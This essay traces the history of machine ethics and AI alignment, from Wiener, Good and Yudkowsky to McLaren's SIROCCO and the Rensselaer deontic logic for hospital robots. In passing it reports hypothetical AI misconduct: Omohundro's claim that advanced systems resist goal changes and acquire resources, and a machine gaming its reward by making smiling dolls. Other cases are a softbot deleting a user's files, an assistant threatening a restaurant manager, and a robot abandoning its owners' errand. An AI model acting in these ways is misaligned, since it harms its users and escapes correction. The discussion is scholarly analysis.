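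Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, had made an influential case for this political approach in 2020. He argued that the central task is to find fair principles for AI among people who disagree, rather than to identify the true moral theory. In his view, no existing theory is likely to contain the whole truth. Even if one did, reasonable people would still reject it, and building it into powerful machines would force it on them.

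Gabriel also separates six things that an AI system might follow: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests, or values. The choice matters for the patient who refuses her medicine. Her instruction is to leave her alone, but she may only intend to put off the dose until after lunch. Her record of skipped doses reveals a preference for not taking it, but she might prefer to take it if she understood the risk. Taking it may be in her interest, but her society may hold that she has a right to refuse. Gabriel favours principles that combine these considerations over picking one of them.

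He considers three ways to find such principles:

- Human rights, which people from many traditions already endorse for different reasons. Rights against harm have wide support but say little about what goals an AI system should pursue.
- John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. They might insist that AI benefit the worst-off.
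- Voting or adding up preferences. Here social choice theorists have proved that no rule for ranking outcomes can meet even some very mild conditions.

The Andersons wanted ethicists to agree before anyone built the machine, whereas Gabriel expects disagreement to continue and looks for a procedure that is fair despite it. But Rawls had asked much the same question about the state decades earlier, and Gabriel acknowledges that he is adapting the answers. Gabriel's work therefore helps rebut the charge that alignment repeated machine ethics, but does little to show that alignment's questions were new to philosophy. The argument from goals in general has the same limit. It does not answer the objection that Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal repeated ideal advisor theories, because those theories did not come from machine ethics.

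There is also a dispute about whether the goals differ. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, point out that "values" has two meanings. It can mean what people prefer, which a machine can learn by observing them, or it can mean defensible ethical principles, which observation alone cannot supply because how people behave does not show how they ought to behave. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, learned from people on Twitter and was soon repeating their racist remarks.

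Kim and colleagues propose using formal logic to state what must be true for an action to be ethically acceptable, and machine learning to help find out whether it is true. For example, a principle might allow a treatment only if the patient has consented, and the data would then be used to find out whether she has. They call this combined approach value alignment, and they also count the deontic logic of Bringsjord's group as value alignment. If they are right to do so, one of the main projects of machine ethics was alignment all along, and we cannot distinguish the two fields by their goals.

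Kevin Baum (2025), in *Disentangling AI Alignment*, distinguishes the goals but treats machine ethics as part of alignment. He imagines that philosophers discover the correct moral theory, Theory T, and that engineers build it into every machine. Under Theory T, a machine should help those in greatest need before running errands for the comfortable. When the Jones family sends its machine out for the weekly shopping, it goes off to dig wells and hand out medical supplies instead. It never comes back, so it is useless to its owners even though it is perfectly ethical by the accepted standard.

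Baum concludes that people must always say which kind of alignment they mean. The kinds differ in whether the machine should meet a moral, legal or safety standard or do what its user intends, in whether the result or the method is being judged, and in whose expectations count. If Peter's AI assistant books a table for his anniversary by threatening the restaurant's manager, the result is what Peter wanted but the method is not acceptable. Even if Peter approves of the threat, other people may not. For Baum, machine ethics covers one part of alignment, getting machines to act for morally good reasons.

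Other recent papers also treat machine ethics and alignment as neither identical nor entirely separate. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes the demands of safety and alignment on artificial moral agents as distinct and sometimes divergent. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) finds a clear overlap, and suggests that machine ethicists would count a machine aligned with human values as an artificial moral agent. The argument from goals is strongest for alignment in the narrow sense of doing what a user intends, and weakest for the early alignment writers, who wanted a machine to do what would be good for humanity.

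### Whether anyone claimed to be first

Nobody seems to have argued in print that alignment researchers were the first to specify, build and test a machine's ethics. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) comes fairly close by stating that the AI safety paradigm "originates with" philosophers like Bostrom and Yudkowsky. But that paradigm is the study of advanced AI as a threat to human existence, and one can start it without having been the first to do those things.

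Vishwanath and Slavkovik say that alignment came decades before machine ethics, but they credit the mathematician Norbert Wiener rather than the alignment community. Wiener warned in 1960 that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. Baum traces alignment's central concern to the same warning. Wiener stated the problem clearly but did not offer a moral standard that a machine could process.

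When Bostrom and Yudkowsky write that "Ethical cognition itself must be taken as a subject matter of engineering", they are contrasting AI with technologies that do not think, such as toasters. They do not claim to have treated ethics as an engineering problem before machine ethicists did, although the quotation can sound that way out of context. Yampolskiy and Fox do call safety engineering a new field, but they add that some work in it had already begun.

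Several of these writers presented their work as an extension of machine ethics. Shulman and colleagues described additional challenges for the field, and Muehlhauser and Helm quoted Moor's advice that "More powerful machines need more powerful machine ethics." Others treated the two subjects as separate. *AI risk bibliography draft*, a reading list on LessWrong, leaves out most of the machine ethics literature, except work that discusses AI as an existential risk. This implies that the omitted work is about a different subject, though it could still have come first.

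## Who came first, and who had read whom

Whether alignment writers were the first to treat ethics as engineering depends on when alignment began. Vishwanath and Slavkovik trace it to Wiener's warning in 1960. The natural starting point for the alignment community itself is Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a nearly book-length design for a benevolent machine.

According to the version history at the back of the work, Yudkowsky put an unfinished section on Friendly AI online in January 2001, circulated a fuller draft from 18 April, and launched version 1.0 on 15 June. In a mailing-list notice that spring, Yudkowsky (2001) described the draft as an "open commentary" version for the community to read before the official launch. Bostrom's paper on superintelligence followed in 2003, and *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* in 2004.

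The three best-known machine ethics systems came after Yudkowsky's early work, so they can't show that he was late. The Rensselaer group presented its deontic logic for robots in 2005, the Andersons described their medical advisor in 2006, and Arkin published his book on the ethical governor in 2009.

The three machine ethics systems came first if alignment began when it got its name. "Value alignment" became a common label only around 2015, when the newest system was about six years old. Machine ethicists therefore did build such systems before today's alignment field took shape, but a critic needs older work to show that they were also ahead of Yudkowsky.

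### What Yudkowsky had in 2001

*Creating Friendly AI* has some of the four marks of the engineering framing. Its rough ethical standard is that a Friendly machine does what you ask as long as this hurts nobody else and causes no involuntary pain or death. Yudkowsky calls descriptions like this "interim results" and spends most of the document on designing a goal system.

In an ordinary program, the goal is whatever the programmers typed, including their mistakes. Yudkowsky's machine would instead treat what the programmers told it as evidence about a goal outside itself, so it could detect and correct mistakes in their description.

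He also proposed a check he called a wisdom tournament. The machine would simulate how it would have behaved if it had been slower, biased, misinformed or tempted to let the ends justify the means. If it still behaved well in these simulations, its good conduct might be strong enough for real life.

The document gives a loose standard and a partial account of how a machine could process it. Nobody had built the machine, so the test, a tournament, existed only as a plan.

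Yudkowsky had more earlier work to build on than he thought, although most of it concerned much weaker machines. He wrote that almost all existing discussion was about "Asimov Laws" and ways of restraining or controlling AIs. In an endorsement printed at the front of *Creating Friendly AI*, the nanotechnology theorist K. Eric Drexler likewise praised the institute for making a start on one of the biggest gaps in people's understanding of the future.

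### Proposals before 2001

Asimov introduced his Three Laws in a short story in 1942, and Wiener published his warning about machines' purposes in 1960, but neither offered a design.

Two later writers came closer to today's idea of alignment, and alignment writers point to both. Muehlhauser and Helm quote *Ethical Machines*, a 1982 paper by I. J. Good, the statistician who had earlier proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion. Good imagined giving a machine many examples of behaviour that people called ethical, along with examples of ethical discussion. The machine would use these to form general theories of ethics, detailed enough to apply in most realistic situations. He made this bottom-up proposal almost two decades before *Creating Friendly AI*.

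They also quote the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who wrote in 1984 about the danger of letting a servant choose the means to our ends. He warned that our goals are ambiguous, and that we may learn too late that the servant has misinterpreted them. He thought the greatest risk would come from programs designed to make themselves more and more powerful, because even a slight, careless design mistake could lead them to put their own goals ahead of ours. Muehlhauser and Helm call this an early discussion of their subject. The passage contains much of the argument from capability, but no proposal for what to build.

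Gips presented his paper on ethical robots in 1991 and published it in 1995. He rejected Asimov's laws because he considered them laws for slaves, and he worked through moral theories as a programmer might. For example, a robot that judged actions by their consequences would first have to predict the results of each action it could take.

In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser published *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent*, which proposed a test. Judges would read descriptions of what a human and a machine had done, without knowing which was which, and say whose conduct was less moral. The machine would pass if they did not pick it more often than the human. Allen and his co-authors saw that the test might be too easy, since humans often behave badly and people may want machines to do better.

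Gips and the *Prolegomena* each supply pieces of the engineering framing on paper. Neither came with a program.

### Programs before 2001

Peter Danielson, the philosopher who later reviewed *Moral Machines*, did write programs. For his 1992 book *Artificial Morality*, he wrote simple ones that played games like the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. The programs could inspect one another's decision rules. Some cooperated only with programs that would cooperate in return, and Danielson ran tournaments to see how these fared. He wanted to find out whether moral constraint could be rational for a self-interested agent, which is an old question in moral philosophy. The tournaments measured how well the programs did for themselves, not how morally they behaved.

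*The First Law of Robotics*, a 1994 paper by Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington, came closer to the concerns of alignment researchers. Weld and Etzioni were working on "softbots", programs that carry out a user's requests by issuing commands to a computer. Suppose a user asks a softbot to bring disk use below 90 per cent. It succeeds, but the user then discovers that it deleted irreplaceable files without backing them up.

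Weld and Etzioni asked how to formalise Asimov's ban on harm so that a planning program could obey it. They offered two kinds of constraint:

- **Don't disturb.** The plan must never make a listed condition false if it was true at the start. If the condition is that every file either exists on disk or has a copy on tape, the softbot may delete a file only after copying it.
- **Restore.** The plan may break a condition for a while, but must put things back by the end. A softbot may unpack a compressed file to read it if it packs the file up again afterwards.

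Under the first constraint, the program need not repair damage it did not cause. A softbot that finds a file already missing can carry on with its task. Without that limit, a softbot asked to free some disk space could be obliged to fix everything wrong with the computer.

They designed the method as an extension of an existing planning program. The safety constraints in the 1998 version of PDDL, the standard language for describing planning problems, were modelled on theirs. But users of their method still had to list the conditions worth protecting, so the method did not define harm. They also asked when a machine should stop a person from harming herself, but did not settle the question. Designers of the care robot face the same question when the patient refuses her medicine.

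In the mid-1990s Bruce McLaren and Kevin Ashley, at the University of Pittsburgh, built Truth-Teller, a program that compares two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. Some of the dilemmas came from the party game Scruples. The program lists the reasons for and against telling the truth in each case, then identifies which reasons the cases share and which apply to only one. For example, it could show that both people stand to gain by staying silent but that only one has a professional duty to the person who would be told. Professional ethicists graded the comparisons and found them reasonable on the whole.

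### How SIROCCO finds the relevant rule

McLaren's second program, SIROCCO, is the most complete system from before 2001. He described it in his 1999 doctoral thesis and in a 2003 journal article. It deals with the ethics of professional engineers in the United States, whose national society has a written code and a board that publishes opinions on particular cases.

In one case, the tenants of an apartment building sue the owner to make him repair defects. The owner's lawyer hires an engineer to inspect the building and testify for the owner. The engineer finds structural faults that the tenants don't know about and that he thinks put them in immediate danger. The lawyer tells him to keep the faults confidential because of the lawsuit, and he does.

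One part of the code tells engineers to put public safety first. Another tells them to keep their clients' information confidential. The board decided that the engineer should have told the tenants and the authorities. SIROCCO does not try to reach a verdict of this kind. It finds the provisions and earlier cases that somebody deciding the case ought to look at, in four steps:

1. A person rewrites the case as a timeline of short statements in a fixed vocabulary. The lawyer hires the engineer, the engineer discovers a hazard, the lawyer demands secrecy, the engineer complies.
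2. The program counts which types of fact occur in the new case, compares them with those in each stored case, and keeps the closest matches. This step is quick and crude, since it ignores who did what and when.
3. It tries to line up the new case with each of these matches in detail, looking for people in similar roles who did similar things in a similar order. It pays special attention to facts that the board had linked to a provision of the code when it explained its decision.
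4. From the best matches, it lists the provisions and past cases likely to be relevant. It may also warn that one provision could override another.

The links in the third step were McLaren's main idea. He thought it was difficult, and perhaps impossible, to define a principle such as "put public safety first" so exactly that a program could deduce when it applies. But each time the board applies the principle, it says which facts made it relevant. Over many decisions, these links come to define the principle by example.

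McLaren tested the program on cases outside its library and compared its lists with the provisions and precedents the board had cited. SIROCCO did better than a program that searched the full text of the cases, and it did worse when McLaren removed its links between provisions and facts.

This gives only limited support to the precision version of the novelty claim. McLaren found a gap between general principles and particular facts, and had to deal with it before his program could run. But legal philosophers already knew about the gap. In 1961, H. L. A. Hart described the "open texture" of rules, using the example of a ban on vehicles in a park that leaves it unclear whether roller skates are included. McLaren's contribution was to measure how far past decisions can help fill the gap.

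On the priority version, SIROCCO is stronger evidence. It takes its standard from the code and the board's decisions, represents it in a form that a machine can process, and was implemented and tested. But SIROCCO only advises. McLaren wanted people to make the decisions, and he tested whether the program found the right material, not whether anyone behaved well as a result. If the machine must govern its own conduct, the candidates are Weld and Etzioni's softbot, which has no ethical test, and systems built after 2001.

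### Applying the same standard to both sides

The answer to the question of priority changes with the date and with the older programs included:

| If alignment began in | because of | the three best-known systems | and the older programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Wiener's warning | came at least 45 years later | also came later |
| 2001 | *Creating Friendly AI* | came 4 to 8 years later | came first |
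| 2015 | the label "value alignment" | came 6 to 10 years earlier | came first |

The 1960 date does not help the priority version much, since Wiener had no connection with the alignment community.

Yudkowsky also had no machine that governed its own conduct and had passed an ethical test, so insisting on one helps the alignment community's 2001 date less than it seems to. Researchers close to the community did not start training systems on human judgments until the second half of the 2010s. For example, in 2017, more than ten years after the Andersons built their advisor, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people which of two short clips looked better.

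Gips and Good wrote proposals before Yudkowsky, and McLaren and then the Andersons had running programs before anyone in the alignment community did. Alignment writers come first only if one counts their proposals and disregards everybody else's, so the claim that they came first fails. Yudkowsky's proposal was, however, far more detailed than Gips's, and it concerned a machine able to rewrite itself, which neither Gips nor McLaren considered.

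### Where the two groups met

Whether the charge of reinvention is fair depends on what people had read, or could easily have read. Machine ethicists and alignment researchers had more opportunities to find each other than Wallach's complaint about being overlooked suggests.

Bostrom's 2003 paper appeared in a conference volume that Iva Smit edited with George Lasker. An earlier volume they edited, from 2002, included Bernd Carsten Stahl's paper on whether a computer can follow Kant's categorical imperative. In 2006 Smit wrote *Why Machine Ethics?* with Allen and Wallach. Bostrom's paper, one of the first academic papers on the dangers of superintelligence, was therefore published where people were already discussing how machines might follow moral rules.

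In November 2005 the Andersons and Chris Armen held a symposium on machine ethics near Washington, sponsored by AAAI, the main American association for AI research. The symposium helped turn scattered projects into a field. The Rensselaer group presented its deontic logic there, and McLaren drew lessons from Truth-Teller and SIROCCO. Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki proposed a "safety valve" that would use statistics to give a machine common sense.

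Hibbard submitted his paper on superintelligent machines to this symposium. His proposal is a good example of somebody trying to specify a powerful machine's values. The machine would learn by reinforcement, with human happiness as its reward, and Hibbard added a condition for each way he expected this to go wrong:

- The machine should give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction with life, so that it does not pander to people's immediate pleasures.
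- It should try hardest to help the least happy, so that a majority cannot gain by oppressing a minority.
- It should go on counting people after they die, at the lowest possible level of happiness. Otherwise it might raise the total by killing people whom it could not console.
- It should take more computing power for itself only if it predicts that people will be happier overall as a result.

Hibbard also replied to critics in "on-line discussions" who had said that such a machine would fill the world with smiling dolls. He thought it absurd to suppose that a superintelligent machine would be worse than we are at recognising a human being. He did not name the critics, but Yudkowsky had used nearly the same example the year before in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, where a machine trained to make humans smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

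His answer works if the machine's reward depends on its best understanding of what a human is, but not if it depends on a fixed signal that a doll can also trigger. In that case, the machine could know the difference between a doll and a human and still make the dolls. Alignment researchers still worry about this problem, which Hibbard presented to machine ethicists in 2005.

The symposium's organisers probably did not accept the paper, since bibliographers of AI risk were still listing it as an unpublished manuscript in 2012. Organisers turn down papers for many reasons, so a rejection would not show that machine ethicists objected to the topic.

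Work from both machine ethics and alignment appeared at the next meeting, the first conference on artificial general intelligence (AI with broad abilities like a human's), held in Memphis in March 2008. Arkin presented the formal part of his design for controlling lethal robots. The same proceedings contain Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives*, which became one of the most influential papers in alignment. Omohundro argued that a sufficiently advanced system would tend to protect itself, acquire resources and resist changes to its goals, whatever those goals were. J. Storrs Hall, who wrote for both audiences, also had a paper there.

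Stan Franklin, who co-edited those proceedings, later wrote with Wallach and Allen about how a general model of the mind could make moral decisions. The proceedings include papers by both Omohundro and Arkin, but people who bought the volume for Omohundro's paper may not have read Arkin's.

Alignment writers also went to conferences where machine ethicists were likely to be. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton presented both of their 2009 papers at a conference on computing and philosophy in Tokyo. Moor, a leading machine ethicist whose scale of ethical agents had helped to define the field, later helped to publish the alignment community's work. He was one of four editors of *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), which included Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter.

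### What alignment writers cited

The early documents barely mention machine ethics. The reference list in *Creating Friendly AI* includes a robot story by Asimov, Joy's essay on dangerous technologies, several novels, and works on evolutionary psychology and nanotechnology. It omits Gips, Weld and Etzioni, McLaren, and Allen and his co-authors. It also includes no modern moral philosophers, though it does include Machiavelli. The list is a slightly unreliable guide to what Yudkowsky knew in 2001, because somebody later added at least one entry, an article from 2002.

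In a separate reading list in the appendix, Yudkowsky recommends two web pages specifically about Friendly AI: Hall's essay *Ethics for Machines* and a criticism of it by Peter Voss. He therefore knew of at least one essay on machine ethics, but he seems to have found it online, among fellow futurists, rather than in an academic journal.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* has no reference list. One reason may be that Yudkowsky considered choosing values less difficult than designing a framework that would not wipe out humanity by default. He warned that arguing about what a Friendly machine should want is "easy, fun, and distracting". Anyone who agreed would have had little reason to search the literature on machine ethics, which is mostly about what a machine should do. But they should still have looked at the literature on ideal advisors, because it was relevant to what Yudkowsky was proposing.

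By 2012 the position had changed. Muehlhauser and Helm cite more than a dozen works of machine ethics, including five articles from a single magazine issue of 2006 that followed the AAAI symposium. They use them in several ways:

- **As support.** They cite the Rensselaer group's symposium paper, together with one by Shulman and colleagues, for the lesson that the design of a machine's goals must be explicit if it is to be safe.
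- **As a source of objections.** They cite *Moral Machines* for the point that even a single rule against harm can be impossible to obey.
- **As proposals to reject.** They say that Thomas Powers's plan for a Kantian machine would fail in a very powerful and literal-minded system, and list other writers' objections to it.
- **As proposals to set aside.** The Andersons' use of Ross comes last in a list of thirteen moral theories that they have no space to examine.

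They also wrongly name McLaren among researchers who let a machine learn general ethical principles from particular cases, and object that such a machine may pick up the wrong principle from a coincidence in its examples. McLaren's program, SIROCCO, takes its principles from the engineers' code of ethics and uses the cases only to help show where they apply. A superficial resemblance between two cases could still mislead it, but an engineer who looked up the cases could notice.

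Muehlhauser and Helm don't mention Arkin in their chapter, even though they cite Omohundro's paper from the same conference proceedings as Arkin's. The omission is surprising because they argue that a powerful machine would get around any rules that stood outside its goals, and Arkin was designing a component, the governor, to stop a machine from breaking explicit rules. They could have tested their argument on this real example.

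Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did more than any other work to bring alignment to a wide audience, and it uses machine ethics less than Muehlhauser and Helm had. Bostrom discusses Asimov's laws and cites Bertrand Russell to show how hard it is to state a rule exactly. Russell had remarked that people do not notice how vague everything is until they try to be precise, and the Andersons had said much the same about programming. Bostrom refers readers to Muehlhauser and Helm on the complexity of human values, but he cites their section on psychology and neuroscience, not the one that discusses machine ethics. McLaren and Powers are not in the bibliography, and Moor appears there as an editor of *Singularity Hypotheses*.

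Two documents then helped make the subject respectable among mainstream AI researchers. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, a 2015 paper by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, lists "machine ethics" among short-term questions of law and ethics. Its example is a self-driving car that must weigh a small chance of injuring someone against near-certain and expensive damage to property. The paper treats the control of much more capable systems separately, as a long-term problem. Defenders of alignment draw a similar division between the two fields.

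The second document is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published in 2016. One problem it describes is how to stop a machine from doing damage that nobody told it to avoid. For example, a cleaning robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to finish. Weld and Etzioni's softbot, which deletes the user's files to free up space, has the same fault.

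Amodei and colleagues acknowledge the earlier paper as a call, more than twenty years before, to formalise Asimov's first law. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had also quoted it on the need to make autonomous agents safe. So the older work that alignment researchers remembered came from two planning specialists who shared their technical background. Neither group gives comparable attention in these documents to the Andersons' search for a moral principle.

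### What machine ethicists cited

Machine ethicists took some interest in early alignment work, but it was limited. In the last chapter of *Moral Machines*, Wallach and Allen discuss Yudkowsky's Friendly AI as one response to the possibility of superhuman machines. They therefore knew about his work by 2009, three years before Muehlhauser and Helm published their survey of machine ethics. But they did not use it in the main part of the book. His goal system assumed a machine that could understand and rewrite itself, which they did not have.

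The Andersons' 2011 collection contains two chapters by Hall. One is about ethics for machines that improve themselves. The other is *Ethics for Machines*, the essay Yudkowsky had recommended ten years earlier. The essay was therefore both background reading for the alignment community and a chapter in the standard academic collection on machine ethics.

Hall did not fully side with either group. In a 2007 book he suggested that intelligent machines might be more moral than humans, partly because people with higher IQs commit fewer crimes. Muehlhauser and Helm object that this treats a machine like a clever person. The link between intelligence and good behaviour in humans may depend on human brains and societies, and a machine need not have anything similar.

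These records make it hard to attribute the later neglect to the two groups being unaware of each other. Yudkowsky may well have been unaware of McLaren in 2001, when SIROCCO was a recent thesis on engineering ethics and machine ethics was hardly a field. After 2012, anyone at MIRI could find the main works cited in a chapter by two of their colleagues. Wallach's complaint fits the many researchers who arrived later better than it fits those at MIRI, since most newcomers learned about the subject from *Superintelligence* or *Concrete Problems*, and neither would have led them to the Andersons.

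## Ethical codes as logic: robots that act only on a proof

The Rensselaer group's deontic logic for robots is the earliest of the three best-known machine ethics systems. In their 2006 paper, Bringsjord and colleagues require a robot to prove that an act is permissible, using a logic people have chosen for it.

Bringsjord's talk *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!* (2006) divides the method into four steps:

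1. People select an ethical theory, or a set of principles or rules.
2. They translate their selection into a deontic logic.
3. They program a computer to construct proofs in that logic.
4. The robot performs an action only if it can prove that the action is permissible. People must be able to read the proof in ordinary English.

The robot needs facts as well as a code. Bringsjord and colleagues would give it general truths, such as those about the order of events in time, and local ones, such as the hospital's floor plan. They chose natural deduction, a style of proof close to the way people argue. For instance, to prove "if P then Q", you suppose P and derive Q. Many automated provers use another technique, but few people can follow its proofs, and human overseers need to be able to follow them.

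The robot must also perform every relevant obligatory action, except where obligations tie or conflict. Without this second condition, a robot could comply by doing nothing.

### Standard deontic logic

Deontic logic is much older than this project. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic*, Ernst Mally published a system in 1926, but it was seriously flawed because it implied that whatever ought to be the case is the case. Georg Henrik von Wright established the subject as a branch of logic in 1951.

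The standard system starts from the ordinary logic of "not", "and" and "if ... then". It adds one operator, Ought(P), which means "it ought to be the case that P". There are three kinds of axiom:

- **A1.** Every truth of ordinary propositional logic.
- **A2.** Ought(if P then Q) → (Ought(P) → Ought(Q)). If a duty brings a second duty with it, anyone bound by the first is bound by the second.
- **A3.** Ought(P) → not Ought(not P). Duties never conflict.

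The logic also has two rules of inference. The first lets a robot infer Q from P and "if P then Q". The second lets it infer Ought(P) if P can be proved from the axioms alone. This covers statements such as "it is raining or it is not", but not "it is raining", so a robot can't use the rule to conclude that whatever happens ought to happen.

P is permissible if it is not the case that not-P ought to be. By A3, then, anything obligatory is also permissible.

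Logicians usually explain the system with possible worlds. Some worlds are ideal, meaning that nobody in them breaks an obligation, and Ought(P) is true when P holds in every ideal world. Our own world need not be ideal, so you cannot infer P from Ought(P).

For a robot's designers, the trouble is that the operator applies to states of affairs. "It ought to be the case that the patient has her medicine" leaves open who should bring it. You could try writing "it ought to be the case that robot 1 brings the medicine", but the philosopher John Horty thought this was the wrong analysis. In *Agency and obligation* (Horty 1996) he distinguished what an agent ought to do from what ought to be the case about the agent, and proposed a separate operator for the first. Bringsjord and colleagues adopted his approach, which uses two operators:

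- Does(R, P): robot R sees to it that P.
- Ought(R, P): robot R ought to see to it that P.

Murakami (2007), in *Utilitarian Deontic Logic and a Sequel*, gives a simplified account of how the second one works. An agent has several options, and each can lead to several outcomes because other agents are choosing too. Every outcome has a value. One option dominates another if it is the better choice whatever the others do. Roughly, the agent ought to see to it that P if all its best options, judged this way, guarantee P.

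For anyone building a hospital robot, it is useful to distinguish what ought to be the case from what the robot ought to do. Suppose a robot can give a patient a drug that will cure her if a second robot has mixed it correctly and kill her if it has not. In the best possible world, the first robot gives the drug and she recovers, so it ought to be the case that the robot gives it. But giving the drug doesn't dominate leaving her alone, because leaving her alone is better if the mixture is wrong. So it is not true that the robot ought to give it.

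Murakami had also worked out axioms for this logic and shown that it is decidable, meaning that a computer can always determine in finite time whether a formula is provable. The Rensselaer group then programmed a version of the logic.

### Two robots in intensive care

The group's worked example is set in 2020, then well in the future. Two robots, R1 and R2, work overnight in an intensive care unit. R1 looks after a patient on life support, and the hospital expects to wean her off it as her strength returns. R2 looks after a patient in fair condition but extreme pain, who needs a very expensive drug.

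Each robot can do one harmful thing. R1 can end its patient's life support without authorisation, to obtain organs for five people who will soon die without them. R2 can delay its patient's pain relief to save the hospital money. Bringsjord and colleagues consider four codes:

| Code | What R1 ought to do | What R2 ought to do |
|---|---|---|
| J | end life support | (no duty given) |
| J* | end life support | delay pain relief |
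| O | (no duty given) | not delay pain relief |
| O* | not end life support | not delay pain relief |

J is a harsh utilitarian code, and J* extends it to the second robot. O is closer to common sense, and O* extends it to the first robot. The group then ranks the four possible outcomes, using plus and minus signs with exclamation marks for emphasis:

| Does R1 end life support? | Does R2 delay pain relief? | Rank |
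|---|---|---|
| no | no | +!! (best) |
| no | yes | − (bad) |
| yes | no | −! (very bad) |
| yes | yes | −!! (worst) |

For each code, they ask the prover whether the best outcome follows. Assume for now that the robots do whatever they ought to do.

- **Under J,** R1 ends life support. Whatever R2 does, the outcome is very bad or worst. The answer is no.
- **Under J*,** R1 ends life support and R2 delays pain relief, which is the worst outcome. The answer is no.
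- **Under O,** R2 delivers the drug on time. R1 has no duty either way, so the outcome may be the best or it may be very bad. The answer is no, because the best outcome is possible but doesn't follow.
- **Under O*,** R2 delivers the drug on time, since O* includes O. R1 also keeps its patient on life support. Those are the two conditions for the best outcome, so the answer is yes.

The overseers should therefore choose O*. The argument is valid, but people made all the ethical judgments when they filled in the ranking. If a harsh utilitarian swapped the labels "best" and "worst", the same prover would produce a proof for choosing J*. The formulas omit the five people waiting for organs, who are the only reason anybody might favour J.

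The example also does not use the rule that a robot needs a proof before it acts. Under O, R1 could not prove that ending life support is permissible, because O contains nothing relevant to that act. The rule would therefore stop R1, and the patient would live despite this gap in the code. But under J, R1 could prove it in one step, since A3 makes every obligatory act permissible, so the rule would not protect the patient from a bad code.

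### From "ought" to "does"

The proof for O* needs the assumption that robots do what they ought to do. The version in the paper is narrower than that. It covers only "stringent" obligations, in which a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to it that P:

Ought(R, Ought(R, P)) → Does(R, P)

Bringsjord and colleagues illustrate the difference with the example of a meeting. You may be obliged to arrive on time, but the obligation is more severe if you are obliged to see to it that you are obliged to arrive on time. The four codes contain only single obligations, such as R1's duty not to end life support, so the assumption, as written, doesn't apply to them.

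The group closes the gap by stipulation, writing that the proofs are easy "assuming that obligations are stringent". Human overseers, working with an interactive prover, have to show that they are stringent. The group adds that the formula has the same shape as the theorem that whatever is possibly necessary is necessary. The comparison is loose, because the theorem reduces a doubled operator to a single one, while the codes require a step from a single obligation to a doubled one.

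In Murakami's simplified version of the logic, that step is valid. Whether a robot ought to do something depends on comparing its options across all possible worlds, so the answer is the same in every world. If R1 ought to keep its patient alive, this remains true whatever R1 chooses, and so R1 also ought, in a trivial sense, to see to it that it ought to. This repairs the proof, but it also makes every obligation stringent, including the one about the meeting, and the assumption then amounts to the claim that robots always do what they ought to.

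That would be plainly false of human beings, and it's close to the flaw in Mally's system. The proof assumes that somebody will build the robots so that it is true of them.

A later check did not rely on the promise. In *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014) rewrote the hospital example in the standard system and tested it with a general-purpose theorem prover called Hyper. They showed that there could be no ideal world in which O* is in force and the best outcome fails to occur. The other three codes failed the test, as before. *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics* (Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg 2015) reports that the check took about two and a half seconds. The result covers only worlds in which nobody breaks an obligation. It also suggests that the example never needed Horty's operators, since the three researchers got the same answers by treating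 "R1 ends life support" as a single unit.

The Rensselaer group had three of the four marks of the engineering framing: a stated standard, a form of it that a machine could process, and a running prover. Its claim to the fourth is weaker, because the prover tested codes and there was no robot whose behaviour anyone could compare with them.

### When somebody breaks a duty

Bringsjord and colleagues name three threats to their method. The most serious is that robots will work with people, who don't always do their duty. The two conditions ensure that robots behave well, but don't cover what robots should do once somebody else has behaved badly.

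The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 why this is hard. The group retells his puzzle with a surgeon called Jones:

1. Ought(surgery). Jones ought to perform a lifesaving operation.
2. Ought(if surgery, then tell). It ought to be that if he performs it, he tells the patient he is going to.
3. If not surgery, then Ought(not tell). If he doesn't perform it, he ought not to tell her that he will.
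4. Not surgery. Jones does not perform it.

Nothing about this situation is impossible, and Bringsjord and colleagues would bet that it has happened. Yet standard deontic logic produces a contradiction from it in four more lines:

5. Ought(surgery) → Ought(tell), from 2 by A2.
6. Ought(tell), from 1 and 5.
7. Ought(not tell), from 3 and 4.
8. Not Ought(not tell), from 6 by A3.

Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other. In ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement, so a robot that reasoned from these premises could prove any act permissible, and requiring a proof would not restrain it. A colleague's misconduct would therefore remove the restraint when the robot's good conduct might matter most.

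Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre show the same problem with an example from data protection law in *A Deontic Logic Reasoning Infrastructure*. A company ought to process personal data lawfully. If it has processed some data unlawfully, it must erase them. If it has processed them lawfully, its agreement with the customer obliges it to keep them. The company processes some data unlawfully. In standard deontic logic, any conclusion then follows from these statements, including an obligation to "kill the boss".

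A programmer could have the robot check its premises for contradictions and stop if it found one. It would then stop every time a colleague failed in this way, which might happen often in a hospital.

Another way out is to rewrite the conditionals. Furbach and colleagues compare three versions of a similar puzzle, in which someone steals though he ought not to, and ought to be punished for it. The first version is inconsistent, like Chisholm's. The second puts the whole conditional inside the operator, as "it ought to be that if he steals, he is punished". This removes the contradiction but also most of the meaning, because nobody steals in an ideal world, and so "it ought to be that if he steals, he is rewarded" would be equally correct. The third version, which Furbach and colleagues prefer, leaves both conditionals outside the operator. It is consistent, but "if he does not steal, he ought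 not to be punished" then follows automatically from the fact that he steals.
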